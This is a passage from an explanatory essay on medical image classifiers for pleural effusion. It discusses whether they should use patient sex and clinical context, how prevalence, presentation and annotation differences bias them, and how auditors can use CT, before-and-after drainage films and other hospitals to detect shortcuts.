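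Whether the adjustment helps depends on the hospital. Suppose doctors order an ultrasound when the probability of effusion is above 55%. The classifier that uses sex flags the 380 men with the sign and none of the women, while the one that ignores sex flags all 700 patients. A 55% threshold implies that avoiding a false alarm matters 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, times as much as finding an effusion. Leaving out the women avoids 160 false alarms and misses 160 effusions, which is a small gain by the doctors' standard. Using sex also raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.82.

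When both classifiers are moved to a hospital where 25% of each sex has an effusion, the sign indicates a 57% chance of fluid in both men and women, but the classifier that uses sex still returns 63% for men and 50% for women. Leaving out the women is now a loss, because it misses 200 effusions to avoid 150 false alarms. Both classifiers have an AUC of 0.80 in this simple example, so comparing AUCs would not reveal the problem.

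A much stronger artificial link between sex and effusion does lower the AUC. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas trained effusion classifiers on Stanford images chosen so that 95% of the women and 5% of the men had an effusion. On test patients without this link, the AUC was 0.818, compared with 0.914 for classifiers trained on images in which effusion was equally common in both sexes.

Effusion rates also vary between hospitals for reasons unrelated to sex. In the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, the share of images labelled positive for effusion ranged from 5.9% in the Spanish collection to 38.6% in Stanford's. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 would mean a 20% chance of fluid in the Spanish collection and a 72% chance in Stanford's. Some of this range probably reflects different labelling, but a classifier that has learned one hospital's rates can be badly wrong at another even if it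 ignores sex.

### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

The Bayes example assumes that men and women differ only in how often they have fluid. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, describe two further ways in which a dataset can link a group to a label. They divide the image into features that the disease produces and features that reveal the patient's group, such as sex. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if the group features add nothing once the disease features are known:

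P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features)

Any of three differences between groups can break this equality.

| Difference | What it changes | Possible example for effusion | Remedy if unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The odds before anyone looks at the film | More of the men in the data have fluid | Balance the data or collect more |
| Presentation | The likelihood ratio of a sign | Women come to hospital later, with larger effusions | Collect better data; there is no general fix |
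| Annotation | What the label means | Reports leave out small effusions more often in women | Relabel everyone by one standard |

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) applies the same scheme to sex and chest radiographs and notes that any of the three would lead an ordinarily trained classifier to rely on sex.

None of these differences is unfair in itself, and Jones and colleagues give a legitimate and an unfair example of each. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, whereas unequal access to dermatologists can make a skin disease appear more common in one racial group than it is. Breast density changes how breast cancer looks in men and women, but a late referral for ultrasound can also make a disease look different. For annotation, they contrast doctors who properly consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis with a program that labels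 reports less accurately in one language.

To tell fair differences from unfair ones, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased hospital where the classifier will work and asking whether the difference would still exist there. If it would, the classifier may use it. This test helps with a labelling program's mistakes, which nobody would want to reproduce, but it helps less when people disagree about what the imagined hospital should be like. Jones and colleagues expect that a medical ethicist will often have to help. Real datasets can also contain fair and unfair differences at once, and they knew of no image-analysis method that could handle both.

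Annotation errors concentrated in one sex are a particular risk because sex is easy to see on a chest film. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) describe an experiment in which 25% of the sick patients in one group were relabelled as healthy. Disease classifiers were trained on the altered labels and tested against the original ones. Where networks had trouble recognising the group (AUC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly. The classifier had to apply the same rule to both groups, so it mostly learned the right one from the correctly labelled group.

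Accuracy fell more for the mislabelled patients when their group was easier to recognise. Sex in MIMIC-CXR was the easiest of the 11 cases to recognise, with an AUC of 0.986, and accuracy there fell significantly even for the men, whose labels were untouched. Jones and Glocker believe the classifier had learned separate rules for men and women, so it had fewer useful examples for each. If reports do leave out more effusions in women, the correct labels for men will not fully make up for it.

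### Should a classifier use context at all?

The case for reporting only the fluid is strongest when a radiologist will read the result. The radiologist already knows the patient's age, sex and history, and may count them twice if the classifier has used them too. Suppose the radiologist takes the 63% for a man with the sign to be based on the film alone, starting from the overall rate of 25%. That would imply a likelihood ratio of 5.1, and combining it with the men's rate of 30% gives 69%. The same mistake for a woman gives 43%. The gap between the sexes grows from 13 to 26 percentage points, although their films show the same sign.

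Radiologists seem prone to this kind of error. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, professional radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information and gave the predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance, but information about the patient did.

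Clinical context can also lead radiologists to see abnormalities that aren't there. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviews a 1993 experiment by Babcook, Norman and Coblentz in which four radiologists read ambiguous chest films of children. When a normal film came with a history suggesting bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, the radiologists found significantly more abnormal features on it. A classifier that ignores the history can provide a check on that tendency.

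People who want a classifier to use all predictive information reply that doctors do the same and usually benefit from it. Castillo and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and concluded that clinical information makes radiologists' interpretations more accurate. According to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, another review found an improvement in 15 of 22 studies, no significant change in six and a decline in one.

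For plain films, the benefit of clinical history may be small. In a 1990 study by Cooperstein and colleagues, which Castillo's team included, five readers interpreted 247 chest films about equally well with and without the history. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 test by Tudor in which clinical information raised five radiologists' average accuracy on plain films from 77% to 80%. Doctors can also discard a history that turns out to be wrong, whereas a classifier's single probability doesn't show how much of it came from context.

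A better argument for using context is that forbidding it can force a classifier to make errors. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) considers a ban on internal features that reveal a patient's group. Under this ban, a classifier would have to flag the same share *q* of men and women. If 30% of men and 20% of women have an effusion, its error rate is at least |0.30 − q| for men and |0.20 − q| for women. These add up to at least 10 percentage points, however clear the films are. Even a perfect effusion classifier would break the ban, since it would flag 30% of the men and 20% of the women.

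This argument works against a ban on encoding sex, but not against a ban on counting sex as evidence of fluid. A classifier could give the same answer for male and female versions of every film and still flag more men, because more men have fluid. Even this weaker requirement is hard to define. Petersen and colleagues outline some of the many ways a patient's sex at birth can affect a medical image, and ask which of them a disease classifier should ignore. Editing out the breast shadow is uncontroversial, but it is less clear whether the edit should also remove the effects of a heart disease that is more common in one sex.

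The remaining position is that the answer depends on the intended use. A classifier that supports a radiologist should report the fluid and leave the context to the radiologist. When a classifier sorts unread films overnight, nobody is there to add the context, so using local rates is easier to justify. If researchers use a classifier to compare how often men and women have effusions, it must not count sex as evidence, or the comparison will partly reflect an assumption built into the classifier. Yang and colleagues similarly say that when a demographic attribute causes disease, a classifier's reliance on it should match the size of that effect, and that the people who deploy the classifier should decide whether to use demographics as a proxy for other causes.

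This position is the most convincing of the three, because the best arguments for the other two each depend on assuming a particular use. But a developer could excuse almost any shortcut by describing the intended use after seeing the results, so the developer must describe it before the audit. A practical compromise is to train the classifier on data in which half the men and half the women have an effusion. The odds of effusion before the film are then 1 for everyone, and the classifier's output odds come close to the likelihood ratio of the film. Each hospital can then combine that ratio with its own effusion rates.

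### Why the data alone cannot decide

In the earlier example, 320 of the 1,000 women show the sign, and 160 of those 320 are labeled as having an effusion. The labels may be right, in which case half of the women with the sign have fluid. Or the reports may have left out the fluid in 50 of the other 160 women, in which case 210 of the 320 (66%) have fluid, slightly more than the 63% of men with the sign. The images and labels are the same in both cases. A classifier should give women lower scores than men with the same sign if the labels are right, but if the reports left out fluid, doing so would copy those omissions.

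In the MIMIC-CXR sample that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of images from White patients were labelled positive for effusion, compared with 16% from Black patients. The Black patients were on average a few years younger, and a larger share of their images came from women. The groups may also have come to the hospital for different reasons, or their reports may have differed in what they mentioned. A classifier can learn the gap even if nobody knows which of these caused it. Jones and colleagues point out that opposing causal graphs can always fit the same dataset, so every method of measuring or correcting bias depends on assumptions from outside the data.

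The direction of an arrow in a causal graph has the same problem. In the Stanford data that Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas used, the mean age was 63.1 for patients with an effusion and 58.7 for those without. They note that this difference does not prove that age causes effusion, though clinical evidence supports it. They also reversed the arrows in a test on coloured images of handwritten digits to see how much a wrong graph matters. The causal method lost its advantage and, on each measure, did as badly as the worse of two simpler methods.

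Good downstream results don't prove that a graph is right either. When the same team added generated chest films to biased training data, the average AUC for effusion was 0.823 with films from the causal method and 0.822 with films from a method that used the same connections without directions.

Unrecorded causes are a further difficulty, as they are for the models that change a patient's sex. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their graph probably leaves some out and that observational data can't test this directly. General frailty, for example, could lead both to a bedside film and to the diseases that produce fluid. If the graph omits frailty, some of frailty's effect would be attributed to the effusion.

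An unfamiliar feature may also be a real sign that nobody has described. As precedents, Glocker and colleagues mention networks that predicted blood pressure and other risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the retina, and networks that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays. A feature missing from radiology textbooks is therefore not necessarily a shortcut. But a feature can also contribute to a high AUC without being a clinical sign, as with the eyeliner that StylEx found in eye photographs.

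### Evidence from outside the dataset

CT scans could show whether the 160 women with the sign and a negative label have fluid. If none of them does, the labels are right, but if 50 do, the reports are wrong. CT can also help with unfamiliar features, because it measures the volume of fluid. A real effect of fluid should usually become stronger as the volume increases, among patients with the same view position and no drain. The scan should be from the same day as the film, because fluid can collect or drain quickly. Doctors do not choose patients for CT at random, so the results may not apply to patients who weren't scanned.

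Comparing films from before and after drainage keeps the patient's age and sex the same, so only the fluid should change much. But if a drain is still in place on the later film, the comparison mixes the effects of losing fluid and gaining a device. Needle drainage avoids this because it leaves no device in the chest. Suppose a classifier's logit falls from 2.5 to −1.5 after needle drainage, but only from 2.5 to 1.0 in similar patients who still have a drain. If the later films show equally little fluid, the drain probably accounts for much of the 2.5-point difference between the later scores.

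An auditor can search the MIMIC-CXR reports for pairs of films taken before and after an effusion was drained. The two films should have the same view position. A radiologist should check the later film, because the lung may take time to expand again and the drainage needle can let air into the chest.

Testing at other hospitals helps most when their practices differ. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could also recognise age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart at new institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well and seemed to depend on confounders. But shortcuts can transfer too, and patterns of error can change unpredictably. Yang and colleagues found that classifiers with larger gaps between age groups for effusion in Boston almost always had larger gaps on outside data (a correlation of 0.98).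 For pneumothorax and groups defined by sex and race together, the correlation was −0.50.

An auditor should therefore choose a hospital that suits the shortcut they suspect. To test view position, the best choice is a hospital that takes bedside films of nearly everyone on certain wards, whether or not they have fluid. If the classifier's advantage disappears there but radiologists can still see the fluid, the classifier was probably relying heavily on view position.
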